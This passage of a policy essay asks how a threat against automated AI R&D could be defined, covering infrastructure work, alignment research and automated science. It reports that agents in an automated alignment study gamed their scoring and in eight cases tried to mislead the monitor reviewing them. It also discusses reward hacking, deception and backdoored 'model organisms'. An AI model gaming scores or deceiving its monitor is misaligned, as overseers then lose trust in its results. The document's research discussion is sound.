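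Their solution divides the chips into groups that each hold a full copy of the model. If a chip fails, its group restarts while the others continue training. The returning group fetches the current weights from neighbouring groups and contributes nothing to the step it missed. The interruption shrinks from 10 minutes to 3, and useful time rises to 80%. The same chips therefore do about 1.8 times as much training, a gain equivalent to more than half a year of average progress in algorithms.

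Unlike this method, most of Beam's reliability fixes were not new. According to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026), Meta had already kept an earlier run productive more than 90% of the time, despite an interruption every three hours. Companies measure productive time slightly differently, but Reflection AI was probably catching up with larger competitors. A developer can therefore gain months of progress from work that adds little to what the industry knows.

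### AlphaEvolve

AI systems now do some of this engineering. The best-documented example is AlphaEvolve, a coding agent that Google DeepMind announced in May 2025. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, explain how it improves a program by trial and selection:

1. A person supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluator, which is code that scores each version.
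2. AlphaEvolve takes earlier versions from a database and shows them, with their scores, to Google's Gemini language models.
3. Gemini proposes edits, and the evaluator runs and scores the new version.
4. Good versions go into the database, and the cycle repeats.

People decide what counts as better, and the system then searches without them. This approach works only where a computer can score the results, which rules out tasks that need experiments by hand.

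Google's data centres waste capacity when a machine has free processors but no free memory, or the reverse. AlphaEvolve found a rule, only a few lines long, for assigning jobs to machines. After testing it in simulation, Google adopted it everywhere, and it recovers 0.7% of the company's computing resources on average. This infrastructure engineering is only partly AI R&D, because the same data centres run search and email. The rule balances the use of ordinary processors and memory, so the capacity it frees may include few of the AI chips that training needs most.

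AlphaEvolve also sped up a kernel used to train Gemini by finding a better way to divide large matrix multiplications into pieces that suit the chip. The kernel became 23% faster on average, and Gemini's training time fell by 1%, which suggests the kernel had taken up about 5% of training time. This belongs to AI R&D if any infrastructure work does, because Gemini sped up its own training. The saving in engineers' time was larger, since AlphaEvolve did in days what used to take them several months. AlphaEvolve also did better with a stronger language model, so the feedback loop should strengthen as Gemini improves.

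In a third project, on chip design, AlphaEvolve removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in Google's TPU chips, and Google put the change into an upcoming TPU. But Novikov and colleagues add that conventional design software later caught the same redundancy independently. The chip would probably have been just as good without AlphaEvolve.

AlphaEvolve sped up the attention kernel by 32% and the code around it by 15% in a transformer that Google runs at large scale. These gains apply to serving the model, so they speed up AI research if copies of the model do research, and otherwise they mainly save money.

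AlphaEvolve's most original results were in mathematics. It found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method from 1969. On more than 50 open problems, it matched the best known answer in about 75% of cases and beat it in about 20%. The case for counting the 48-multiplication method as AI R&D is weak, even though AI models do an enormous amount of matrix multiplication. The method saves only 2% of the multiplications, and the gain in Gemini's training came from the kernel instead.

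So the discovery that mathematicians had sought for 56 years did not speed up Gemini, while a better way of cutting up matrices did.

A year later, Google DeepMind's update *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described the system as a regular tool for designing TPUs. The system had also found better rules for managing a cache (fast temporary storage) in two days, which had previously taken people months. Outside customers used it too. The delivery company FM Logistic improved its routes by 10.4%. The payments company Klarna doubled the training speed of one of its largest models, and Schrödinger, which makes software for drug and materials research, trained its models of the forces between atoms about four times as fast. Both training speed-ups are far larger than the 1% for Gemini, but neither company was building a frontier model, so the speed-ups probably did little to bring the next frontier model closer.

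Even the type of chip is a poor guide to what the code is for. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes AlphaEvolve tuning TPU code for a form of encryption that lets computers work on data without decrypting them. An inspector who saw AlphaEvolve rewriting TPU code could not tell from that alone whether Google was speeding up Gemini.

If an any-part test covered infrastructure engineering, Google might have met it in 2025 with the 1% saving, depending on whether writing the evaluator counts as part of the work. A government seems unlikely to sabotage a data centre over a 1% saving, so the test would also need to specify a minimum effect.

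The threshold would also have to specify that AI does the work. Of 99 recorded failures in Beam's reinforcement learning, the company's systems resolved 89 automatically, but mostly with conventional software that detects a fault and restarts a job. Engineers have automated such tasks for decades without language models.

### The same agents, and often the same code

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged, and it also builds websites for online shops. Working on model-training code and working on a shop's website require largely the same skill, because in both cases an agent has to read unfamiliar code, find what is slow or broken, change it and test the result.

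Much of the software is the same too. Reflection AI manages its chips with Kubernetes, a system that many companies use to run websites. It stores measurements in a general-purpose database and sends alerts through a commercial service for handling outages. Some of its improvements would be familiar to any web developer. The programming language Python occasionally pauses to free unused memory. When thousands of machines pause at different times, they delay one another, so engineers made them all pause together every 50 steps. Another team redesigned the collection of measurements, cutting the time it took from about 15 seconds per measured step to one.

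Some of the most useful fixes come from outside the company. A widely used communication library had a bug that left training jobs hanging when a network card failed, and the next version fixed it. The fix helped every AI developer using the library, and someone who worked for none of them could have written it.

A threshold that covered all automated programming would cover most of the software industry. One that exempted ordinary software would need a way to identify it, and the agent doing the work, the skill it uses and the code involved are not enough to do that. The remaining criteria are the work's purpose, how much it speeds up AI development, and whether it is research at all.

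### How statisticians separate research from programming

Governments have long needed to tell research from routine programming, because they measure R&D spending and many give tax relief on it. Their common reference is the Frascati Manual of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. Work counts as R&D under the manual only if it meets five criteria. OECD's *Implications of software development for R&D measurement* (2025), a draft annex that the organisation opened for public comment, explains how they apply to software:

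- The work must be novel, in that it aims to add to what the industry knows. Customising or imitating existing software does not count.
- It must be creative, with ideas that are not obvious. Copyright protects almost any code, so it proves nothing.
- The outcome must be uncertain for scientific or technical reasons. Doubts about whether customers will buy the product are irrelevant.
- It must be systematic, which means that somebody plans it, budgets for it and keeps records.
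- The result must be transferable or reproducible, so that others can build on it.

National rules give more specific exclusions. The American survey of business R&D excludes routine debugging, adding functions to existing programs and writing new software based on known methods. Britain's tax authority presumes that maintenance and fixes are not R&D unless a new problem forces the research to begin again. It accepts that combining standard parts can be R&D if a competent professional could not readily work out how to make them function together.

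Companies don't always find these distinctions workable. Amazon told the American securities regulator that it develops and maintains its products at the same time, and that any dividing line would be "imprecise". The OECD treats this as a warning about the quality of its data. The problem would be more serious for a deterrence trigger, because a company that cannot separate research from maintenance in its own accounts cannot easily do so for a foreign government.

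### Applying the criteria to four tasks

Suppose four AI agents work on different tasks. The first finds and corrects a wrong setting that leaves half the chips idle during training, which doubles the training speed. The second develops the recovery method of Salpekar and colleagues. The third builds a checkout page for an online shop from standard components. The fourth invents a method of planning delivery routes that beats every known one.

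The table applies the OECD's criteria to these tasks, with the likely effect on AI progress alongside.

| Task | Novel | Creative | Uncertain | Systematic | Transferable | Speeds up the next frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting the setting | No | No | No | Usually not | Yes | A great deal |
| New recovery method | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | A great deal, in very large runs |
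| Checkout page | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| New route planner | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Hardly |

It was uncertain whether the recovery method would damage the model, because the number of working groups changes during training. Salpekar and colleagues had to test this, and found no significant harm in experiments with 256 chips. There is no similar doubt about the wrong setting once the agent has found it.

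By these criteria, the recovery method and the route planner are R&D, and the other two tasks are not. A state that feared faster AI progress would want to cover the recovery method and the corrected setting. The criteria would instead include the delivery company's route planner and leave out the corrected setting, which doubled training speed. Beam's reliability fixes and AlphaEvolve's mathematics show that novelty and effect also diverge in practice, though four invented tasks cannot show how often.

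A fix that doubles training speed is also plausible. In steady operation, Beam's initial training used only 21% of its chips' theoretical capacity. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* cites a system at ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, that reached 55.2%. That system trained a different kind of model on different chips, so part of the gap is unavoidable, but the gap is large enough that fixable mistakes could explain much of it.

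The last two criteria, systematic work and transferable results, also do little to separate research from routine work by AI agents, because agents can easily record every step and code is easy to copy. The distinction therefore depends mostly on novelty, creativity and uncertainty, which a rival has no particular reason to care about. A state worried about a rival's pace should object as much to a speed-up from an obvious idea as to one from a novel idea.

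### Software inside a larger project

Another OECD rule gives a more sensible result for the corrected setting. Software work that isn't research on its own still counts as part of an R&D project if the project as a whole meets the five criteria, the software is necessary to it, and the software serves only that project. Training a new frontier model is probably R&D as a whole, since nobody can be sure how well the model will turn out. The correction is necessary to make full use of the chips, and it also meets the last condition if the faulty setting affected only that training run. Work on a checkout page doesn't count under this rule because it isn't part of a project that meets the five criteria.

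Australia's tax rules similarly distinguish between "core" and "supporting" R&D. A company that adapts production-line software for an experiment may claim the work as supporting R&D but not as core R&D.

This rule classifies work by its purpose, as a deterrence trigger would have to, but its condition that software serve only one project fits AI companies badly. The OECD suggests checking whether the software earns revenue by itself. Software for serving a model often does, because customers pay to use the model, but the same software may also run automated AI researchers or carry out reinforcement learning. Statisticians can divide the cost between the two uses, and the OECD advises companies to keep records that let them do so, but a government deciding whether to attack a data centre needs a yes-or-no answer.

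Automation creates a problem for any definition based on the Frascati criteria. The OECD observes that, as companies automate machine learning, the steps may become routine, which could "call into question" whether they still count as R&D. Excluding routine work makes sense for a tax office, which has no reason to subsidise work with a predictable result, but it would be perverse in a deterrence trigger. The better AI systems became at AI research, the less of their work would count as research, and a fully automated programme could fall outside the boundary because all its work had become routine. Britain's test of what a competent professional can readily work out has the same weakness if AI agents come to set the standard of competence.

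### Private improvements and shared ones

A better boundary would drop novelty as a test. It could cover any infrastructure work that materially speeds up training or experiments on general-purpose models. This would include the corrected setting and the recovery method, but not the checkout page or the route planner. It would also exclude most of what Epoch AI lists under keeping finished models running for the public, unless the same software also served AI researchers or reinforcement learning. AlphaEvolve's kernel would count only if a 1% speedup were considered material.

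A threat could leave out repairs to shared software, such as a communication library that everyone can download, because they do little to widen a rival's lead. Chip-design tools that everyone can buy could be left out for the same reason. The threat would then cover only the improvements that a developer keeps to itself. For example, Reflection AI built its private training framework from an open-source one, so its later changes to the private framework would count, but changes to the public version would not.

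A rival could try to exploit this exemption by publishing its infrastructure work. That would be less harmful than most relabelling, because publication gives everyone the improvement, including the state that made the threat. The rival could still use a fix privately for six months before releasing it, so the exemption would have to begin on the day of publication.

An outside government would struggle to apply any of this because private fixes leave few traces it could see. It would need information from inside the company about what had changed, and a setting that doubles training speed may be a single line of code.

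## Alignment and safety research

A state could include infrastructure engineering in its threat without making anyone less safe, but it may want its rival to do more alignment research, because that research makes loss of control less likely. Alignment research also makes a model more useful to its developers by making it do what they intend more reliably, which increases the danger to a state that fears domination. Exempting alignment research could therefore protect some of the recursive AI development that the threat is meant to deter, but including it could make any such development that continues less safe.

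### How a safety technique became a product

The best-known case is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Paul Christiano, Dario Amodei and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind introduced its modern form in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). They worried that people often cannot specify exactly what they want from an AI system, and that a system with a badly specified goal may do harm. So they showed people pairs of short clips of a simulated robot and asked which was better. A model learned to predict these choices, and the robot learned to move in ways the model scored highly. After about 900 comparisons, the robot could do a backflip, which is hard to define in code.

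In 2022 OpenAI applied the method to its language model GPT-3. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al.) reported that people preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion weights, trained this way, to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. For the full-size model, the extra training took less than 2% of the computing used for GPT-3's initial training. OpenAI released ChatGPT, trained in much the same way, later that year.

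Christiano still defended the work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He argued that researchers need basic methods in place before they can study harder alignment problems. He also thought that holding RLHF back would have hidden how capable models already were and made later progress more abrupt. Casper, Davies and colleagues were more critical in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), partly because people approve of answers that merely look right. RLHF probably improved safety less than its inventors hoped, while making models more useful than they expected. In 2017 it was used to teach a simulated robot to do backflips, so a government classifying research then would have had little reason to expect ChatGPT.

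### AI agents as alignment researchers

AI agents can now do some of this research themselves. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, an Anthropic study from August, gave agents ten known failures to fix in small open models with roughly two to seven billion weights. The failures included deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored). For each failure, the process ran as follows:

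1. Four agents surveyed earlier research on the problem.
2. Five other agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, read the survey and the results so far. Each proposed a training method and described it in a short paper.
3. A monitoring model read the code and rejected any method that used test data or copied answers from a stronger model.
4. The agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip.
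5. A separate program scored the result and posted it for all five agents to see. They repeated the cycle for up to 48 hours.

On each safety test, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

share closed = (new score − old score) ÷ (perfect score − old score)

Chen and colleagues combined the scores from three to five tests by taking their geometric mean, which penalizes uneven results. A method that closed 80%, 80% and 10% of the gap on three tests would score 40%, compared with an ordinary average of 57%. They also disqualified any method that significantly worsened the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

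The best methods closed between 26% (for sycophancy) and 96% (for reward hacking) of the gap. All ten beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the failures. The agents overtook the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. On jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into giving harmful answers, the best AI method closed 67% of the gap and the best human idea closed 10%. The comparison favored the agents because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so some of it was luck. But agents that started from a researcher's idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction,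 which suggests that they needed little guidance on problems of this kind.

In a smaller trial, Claude Sonnet 5 did a small part of the work of aligning a somewhat more capable successor, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. It could create training data but not new training methods. In about 60 hours, it produced about 2,400 examples that closed 65% of the safety gap. The version that Anthropic released after its full alignment training closed 72%.

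All these failures already had tests, so the study provides little evidence about problems that nobody knows how to measure. Chen and colleagues also did not check whether the fixes still work after heavy reinforcement learning on other tasks, and people chose the failures and approved the tests. Even so, if alignment research counts as AI research, the project comes about as close to meeting an any-part test as Anthropic's earlier experiment on weak supervisors did.

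### Would the same agents improve capabilities?

Little in this process is specific to safety. A developer could replace the deception tests with coding tests and keep the agents, the shared results and the scoring program. The training methods are also general. For power seeking, 95% of the agents' proposals used preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers and derives from RLHF. Chen and colleagues expect alignment to improve more slowly than capability, because feedback on capability is easier to get.

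Some of the ten failures also limit what a model can do. A model that exploits flaws in its scoring wastes training meant to teach it a skill. One that obeys instructions hidden in a web page is a poor choice for unattended work. Fixing either problem would make a model safer and better at AI research.

Half an hour of training can change how a small model uses the abilities it has, but it probably can't add much new ability. A government should therefore not assume that agents that closed 96% of the gap on reward hacking would do the same on a hard mathematics test.

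The overlap may be greatest in the most ambitious alignment research. For example, a reliable way for weaker models to supervise stronger ones would help people control AI systems that surpass them, but it would also let developers train models on tasks that people cannot grade, which are among the tasks where AI now improves most slowly. The second effect is an inference, but it suggests that exempting only "serious" alignment research would not solve the problem.

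### Exempt it, include it or set conditions

The case for exempting safety research is that it must keep pace with capability. Wen, Qiu and colleagues write in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that human researchers are the bottleneck in alignment because there are more promising ideas than people to pursue them. If a state threatened to act against automated alignment research, a cautious rival would have to keep that work at human speed. The rival might still let AI systems help with everything else up to the threshold, which would widen the gap between what its models could do and what it could control.

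The argument for including safety research is that an exemption would provide cover for automated capabilities research. A rival could run the agents from the August study on coding tests and call the project a study of reliability. That description might even be accurate, since a method that fixes reward hacking may improve both safety and capabilities. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* counts safety and security research as part of AI R&D, though it urges companies to track how far AI has automated each kind of research. That definition suits a study of automation, but if a threat covered the automation of any part of AI R&D, it would make automated safety work a reason for sabotage.

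A compromise would allow alignment research to proceed under observation. In his November essay, Amodei proposed that the law require AI companies to admit embedded evaluators, who are outsiders with roughly the access of an employee. Anthropic has begun working with some. These evaluators could see whether an alignment team was running coding tests. But a foreign government would have to trust them, and it might not if the company or the company's government had chosen them.

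A limit on computing power would require less trust in people's descriptions of their work. The August study shows that useful alignment research can use little computing power. Its 1,601 training attempts, at half an hour each, took about 800 chip-hours. Even at the chip's full theoretical speed, that is about 3 × 10²¹ operations in total, less than a third of the level at which MIRI's draft treaty would start monitoring a single training run. This total excludes the computing used to run the agents, which a limit would also have to count.

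A tight limit could block the most important alignment work. Chen and colleagues point out that harder failures may appear only when agents work for days, so researchers would need many long runs to study them. Lifland favours capping the computing that companies devote to all AI R&D. Nobody would then have to separate safety research from capabilities research, but a company could use its whole allowance for capabilities.

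### Whether to rely on AI for alignment at all

The argument for an exemption assumes that automated alignment research works. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI dispute this in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that weaker AI can help with tasks such as examining a model's internals, but that an AI able to solve the hard part of alignment would already be too capable to trust. They add that people who don't know how to solve the problem would struggle to tell a real solution from a convincing mistake. Lifland is sceptical too, and calls the companies' plans to speed up safety research with AI "nebulous".

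The essay *Can we safely automate alignment research* sets out a more hopeful plan, which would begin with research that people can check by experiment. Automated researchers would do a huge amount of work on methods for evaluating AI, including ways to detect scheming, in which a model behaves well to hide other aims. Better evaluation would then make it safer to automate research that is harder to check.

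The August study supports the first step of this plan. Chen and colleagues used an objective test to check whether each fix worked, so they did not have to rely on the agents' own claims. The agents cheated in 39 of the 1,601 attempts. Most often they resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping to score higher by chance, and in eight cases they tried to mislead the monitor that reviewed their proposals. None of the methods reported in the study came from these attempts. But the researchers say that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and they cite a warning in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis et al., 2026) that errors may go unnoticed where success depends on human judgement. MIRI's objection concerns that kind of work, so the study does little to answer it.

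If MIRI is right, exempting alignment research would protect a project that runs very capable AI on research nobody can check. But a threat against the same project would stop the work most likely to help people survive recursive self-improvement if MIRI's critics are right. An exemption limited to alignment research whose results people can test fits the evidence better than a general one.

### Anthropic's 14-day rule

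Anthropic has adopted a rule that tries to separate safety research from capabilities research. On 30 November 2026, its CEO, Dario Amodei, announced that, as an experiment, the company will not use any model that advances the frontier for "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models" for 14 days after training it. Häggström (2026) quotes the passage in full in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. The delay could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

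Under the rule, alignment researchers can use the new model at once, which gives them a two-week head start. The rule defines capabilities research by its aim and leaves mixed cases to Anthropic's judgement. A project to stop reward hacking has a safety aim and would presumably go ahead, even if it made the next model learn faster. It is less clear whether the rule covers a faster kernel, which improves training but does not change what a model can do at a given level of training.

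The law Amodei proposes in the same essay uses a different test. For perhaps 60 to 90 days, companies could not use a much more capable model "to enhance the capabilities of future frontier AI models". This test depends on what the model's work does, whatever the researchers intended, so the same project on reward hacking might have to wait. Amodei presumably did not intend a large difference, but a rival state reading both texts could reasonably find one.

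The more a developer loses by waiting, the more reason it has to pass off capabilities research as alignment research. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that the 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days, because research continues with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Lifland's estimates are similar. Häggström considers the promise hopelessly inadequate. One advantage of a short delay is that Anthropic has little to gain from mislabeling its research, whereas a company facing sabotage would have much more to gain.

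### The research exemption in the EU AI Act

Article 2(6) of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, exempts AI systems and models that a developer creates and uses "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". The Act does not define that phrase. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2026) examines what it might cover inside an AI company.

A recital, one of the explanatory passages at the start of the Act, contrasts scientific research with "product-oriented" research. EU chemicals law makes a similar distinction, so Pistillo borrows its definitions. Under that law, scientific research takes place under controlled conditions and uses less than one tonne of a substance a year, while product research develops a substance further or scales up its production. Pistillo takes two tests from these definitions, the scale of the work and its purpose.

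By these tests, two kinds of alignment research may count as scientific. Interpretability research studies how a model computes its answers. OpenAI, for instance, trained models structured like its old GPT-2 and forced most of their weights to zero, which made their workings easier to follow. "Model organisms" are models that researchers deliberately give a flaw, such as a hidden trigger for bad behaviour, to see whether safety training removes it. Neither kind of research aims to improve a product. Pistillo classes better use of chips as product-oriented, along with training methods that patch weaknesses in current systems.

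On this reading, if a company applied the August study's fixes to a commercial model, much of the study would probably fall outside the exemption. Claude Opus 4.8, which carried out the research, would have trouble qualifying for it in any case, because Anthropic built the model for many purposes. The Act's wording leaves open whether a system built solely for research could qualify if the model inside it did not.

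Pistillo has doubts about both tests. Small scale cannot be essential to pure science, because some pure science is enormous, like the Large Hadron Collider. Purpose is unclear because a scientific finding may later shape a commercial model, as when an AI system develops a new learning method and a developer builds its next models on it. "Scientific research" in the Act also may not refer to AI research at all.

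### Intent, measured effect and scale

The two attempts and the checks in the August study suggest three criteria for an exemption: what the researchers intend, how much the work raises general capability, and what they train and at what scale. The table applies these criteria to the main cases, using the stated aim as evidence of intent.

| Work | Stated aim | Effect on general capability | What people or agents trained |
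|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF on a simulated robot, 2017 | Safer ways to set goals | None at the time | A small experimental system |
| RLHF on GPT-3, 2022 | Alignment | Much more useful answers, but losses on some standard tests | A leading language model |
| Small models in the study by Chen and colleagues | Alignment | Checked only for losses | Models of about 2–7 billion weights |
| Claude Sonnet 5's work on Opus 4.8 | Alignment | Unclear | An early version of a frontier model |
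| A deliberately flawed test model | Understanding failures | None expected | Usually a small or outdated model |

The main weakness of intent as a criterion is that it doesn't distinguish between the projects in the table. The researchers in every project were trying to make AI safer or to understand its failures, but two of the projects trained a leading model. Intent is also the easiest criterion to fake and the hardest for a foreign government to check.

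The choice of tests can decide whether a method counts as improving capability, so measuring its effect is less objective than it seems. When Ouyang and colleagues first trained GPT-3 with human feedback, it got worse on several standard tests of reading and translation, and they had to adjust the training to limit the damage. An inspector with only those tests would have concluded that training with human feedback slightly reduced capability. What counts as a capability has also changed. Following instructions was the goal of alignment training in 2022, but Chen and colleagues treat it as a general capability that alignment training must not harm. Their check looks only for losses in capability, so a method that greatly improved a model's mathematics would pass. To be used for the threshold, it would have to detect gains as well.

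What people train, and at what scale, is the most practical of the three criteria. A state could exempt research that only examines or tests models, or that trains only small ones, whatever its purpose. It could then allow alignment training on frontier models if outside observers were present. This would exempt most interpretability research and the cheap experiments in the August study, but the threshold would still cover RLHF on GPT-3 and Claude Sonnet 5's work on its successor.

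Such an exemption would still let automated research improve frontier models, because ideas discovered on small models often work on large ones. The agents' safety fixes carried over to models 4.7 times larger, and a better way to train a model to write code might carry over just as well. A rival could let AI systems search for such methods on small models, within the exemption, and have people apply the best ones to its next frontier model.

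## Automated science in other fields

Unlike alignment research, most automated research in mathematics, biology and materials science has nothing to do with AI models, so it has an obvious claim to an exemption. However, some of its results help to build better AI, and the systems doing it can often do AI research too.

### What AI systems do now

AI has gone furthest in mathematics, where a computer can check the result. Aarhus University distinguishes informal systems, which write arguments in ordinary language for experts to check, from formal systems, which write proofs in a language such as Lean. Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from the last.

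On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published hundreds of new mathematical results. According to its *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, an internal frontier model produced them, and the average result took as much computing as about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) very roughly estimate in *On mass-produced math* that each result cost $100 to $1,000. The model tried about 4,000 open problems and made progress on 372. OpenAI counts 63% of those as fully solved, and 42% came with a complete Lean proof. OpenAI withdrew three proofs within days. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most results came from a single prompt to a single agent, so in most cases people did little beyond choosing the problems.

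In November, Google released six mathematics papers by Cogentic, a team of AI agents running on Gemini 4. *谷歌研究院发布6篇由AI完成的数学论文，包含数论、博弈论、图论* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news report, says the agents worked from only the problem statements, without a mathematician's help. A week later, Cogentic proved one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, a set of predictions in number theory from the 1980s. This time a mathematician, Carlo Pagano, guided the work, according to Radar Digital's *DeepMind claims proof of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026).

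Carl Franzen writes in VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) that people still set the agenda, supply the first strategies and interpret the results. However, people apparently did not supply the strategies for Google's six papers.

Biology and materials science are different because no program can confirm that a drug works. A model can predict a protein's shape or suggest a stable crystal, but a person or robot still has to make the substance and test it. *Unlocking Scientific Intuition & Reasoning at Digital Speed* (Kohli, 2026) accordingly treats AI as a new instrument that scientists use to get past bottlenecks in their fields.

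### Why proposals exempt it

Much of what governments hope to gain from AI, such as new medicines and better batteries, would come from these fields. Even Scher and colleagues, who would halt progress towards superintelligence for decades if necessary, exempt application-specific work in their draft treaty unless it advances general capabilities. They also suggest offering countries access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses as a reason to join. A threat comes with no such reward, so its success depends even more on leaving the rival something worth keeping.

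Without an exemption, an any-part test would be far too easy to meet. Google might have met it with a paper on graph theory. The United States could hardly threaten China over automated mathematics while American companies publish hundreds of automated results, and neither government is likely to keep people working on every drug project to satisfy the other.

### Results that come back to AI

The exemption for other fields can let through research that helps to build the next AI model. Google (2026) reported in August that agents running on its Gemini 3.7 Flash model had solved seven open problems, which it listed under mathematics and theoretical computer science. One was about quantising language models, which means storing their weights with fewer digits. A quantised model needs less memory, so the same chips can run more copies of an AI researcher. Any sensible definition of AI R&D would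 include this work, even though Google listed it under other fields.

Another of the seven was in convex optimisation, the study of problems in which a solution that no small change can improve is the best one overall. Training a large model is also an optimisation problem, but not a convex one, so the theory may or may not help.

Faster algorithms are often less useful than they sound. One of Google's November papers gives a new method of factoring large numbers, with a proven limit on its running time. The formula for that limit contains a constant of 105, compared with about 1.92 for the method people use, so the new method doesn't speed up factoring in practice. Many of the other results are proofs that something cannot be done. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a list of the October results in computer science and related fields, includes a limit on how well a program with little memory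 can learn from data, which might save researchers a fruitless search but won't shorten a training run.

Research on chip materials and neuroscience takes longer to affect AI development. Manufacturers have to make chips with a new material before data centres can use it. Experiments on cats' visual cortex around 1960 inspired convolutional networks, later the standard design for image recognition, but engineers did not build the first ones until about 1980. AI could shorten such delays, though probably not to a few months.

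Mathematics can also contribute to AI development in a less obvious way. Lean proofs are checked solutions, so developers can train models on them. OpenAI could have used its model's 4,000 attempts this way, whether or not it did, and it says it will keep using mathematics to evaluate its internal frontier models. The same run of agents can therefore contribute to number theory, provide training data and test the next product.

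A state could deal with most of these leaks by limiting the exemption. It could exclude research on how to train or run general-purpose models, which would cover the quantisation result, and treat checked proofs like other training data.

### The same model, set to other work

A more serious leak is that the system doing the science is often a general-purpose model. DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts protein shapes and cannot write training code. But the strongest systems for research mathematics, according to Aarhus University, are typically sets of agents built on general frontier language models. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* credits its August results to an early version of Astra, "our next major model". Outside companies can also use such models. Clark, in *Import AI 480*, describes a startup whose research system ran on an unreleased Anthropic model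 and, on the third day, proved a conjecture about quantum computers that had been open since 2008.

OpenAI has shown how quickly a developer can apply such a model to something new. After its researchers heard rumours that others had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems, a famous set of open questions in mathematics, the company started a new internal model on the remaining ones on 1 September. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that the effort used roughly 10,000 agents and cost millions of dollars. The agents proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down in finite time, which took them about 88 hours according to The Next Web.

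Hendrycks and colleagues also imagine ten thousand AI researchers in their account of a recursion. OpenAI's agents were working on fluids, but the company could have given them a problem in model training instead. They might have done worse at it, because a new training method, unlike a proof, needs experiments, and skill at proving theorems is little evidence that a model can tell which experiments are worth running.

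An exemption for application-specific AI therefore has two possible meanings. If it covers only systems built for one field, it exempts AlphaFold but not OpenAI's work in mathematics. If it covers any system currently used in one field, it exempts both, along with 10,000 agents that could switch to AI research the next day.

### Ability and use

A trigger can depend on what a system can do, as in the Sanders–Casar bill, or on what its owner is using it for, and the two kinds of trigger require different evidence.

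| | Ability | Use |
|---|---|---|
| What a state must find out | Whether the model could do AI research without people | Whether it is doing so, and for which developer |
| Where evidence might come from | Tests of released models, published results, leaks about unreleased ones | The agents' instructions, code and job records, or an insider |
| How fast the answer can change | Over weeks or months, as new models arrive | Within a day |
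| What the rival must do to comply | Not build the model, or not keep it | Stop the work |

Automated science makes AI ability easier to observe. When a company publishes a proof by a model that outsiders can't test, the proof is still evidence of what the model can do. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson remarks in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026) that OpenAI and Anthropic now upload such papers without even a press release. A foreign analyst could therefore learn a good deal by watching a public website. But the evidence is selective. OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of its October results, so outsiders have to take its word for how little people contributed to the rest.

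It is much harder to see what an AI is being used for. Under MIRI's draft treaty, inspectors would start by checking whether chips are training a new model or running an existing one. That check can't distinguish an agent proving a theorem from one designing a training method. The experiments an agent runs would be better evidence, because AI research usually involves training many small models and a mathematics programme has little need to. But biologists and chemists also train models for their own work, and an agent can spend days improving training code without training anything.

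A laboratory may not know everything its agents have found. *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* (Faisal, 2026) reports that one of OpenAI's November papers contained a second major result, which the company had missed and two outside mathematicians noticed. A laboratory could likewise overlook a result useful for training, and a foreign government would be even less likely to notice it.

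Only a trigger based on how models are used fits the reason for the exemption, because a trigger based on ability would also cover the models that medical researchers use. But a programme can switch its models to AI research overnight, and a state that ignored ability would get no warning. It makes more sense for a state to watch a programme closely once its models can do AI research, and to act once the programme uses them for it.

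### A faster way to multiply matrices

Suppose a national laboratory runs an automated science programme on a general-purpose model, with agents that study physics and materials. While doing that work, and without being told to look for it, the agents discover a faster way to multiply matrices, the main operation in training AI models. No such case is on record, but recent results in mathematics limit what the discovery could be.

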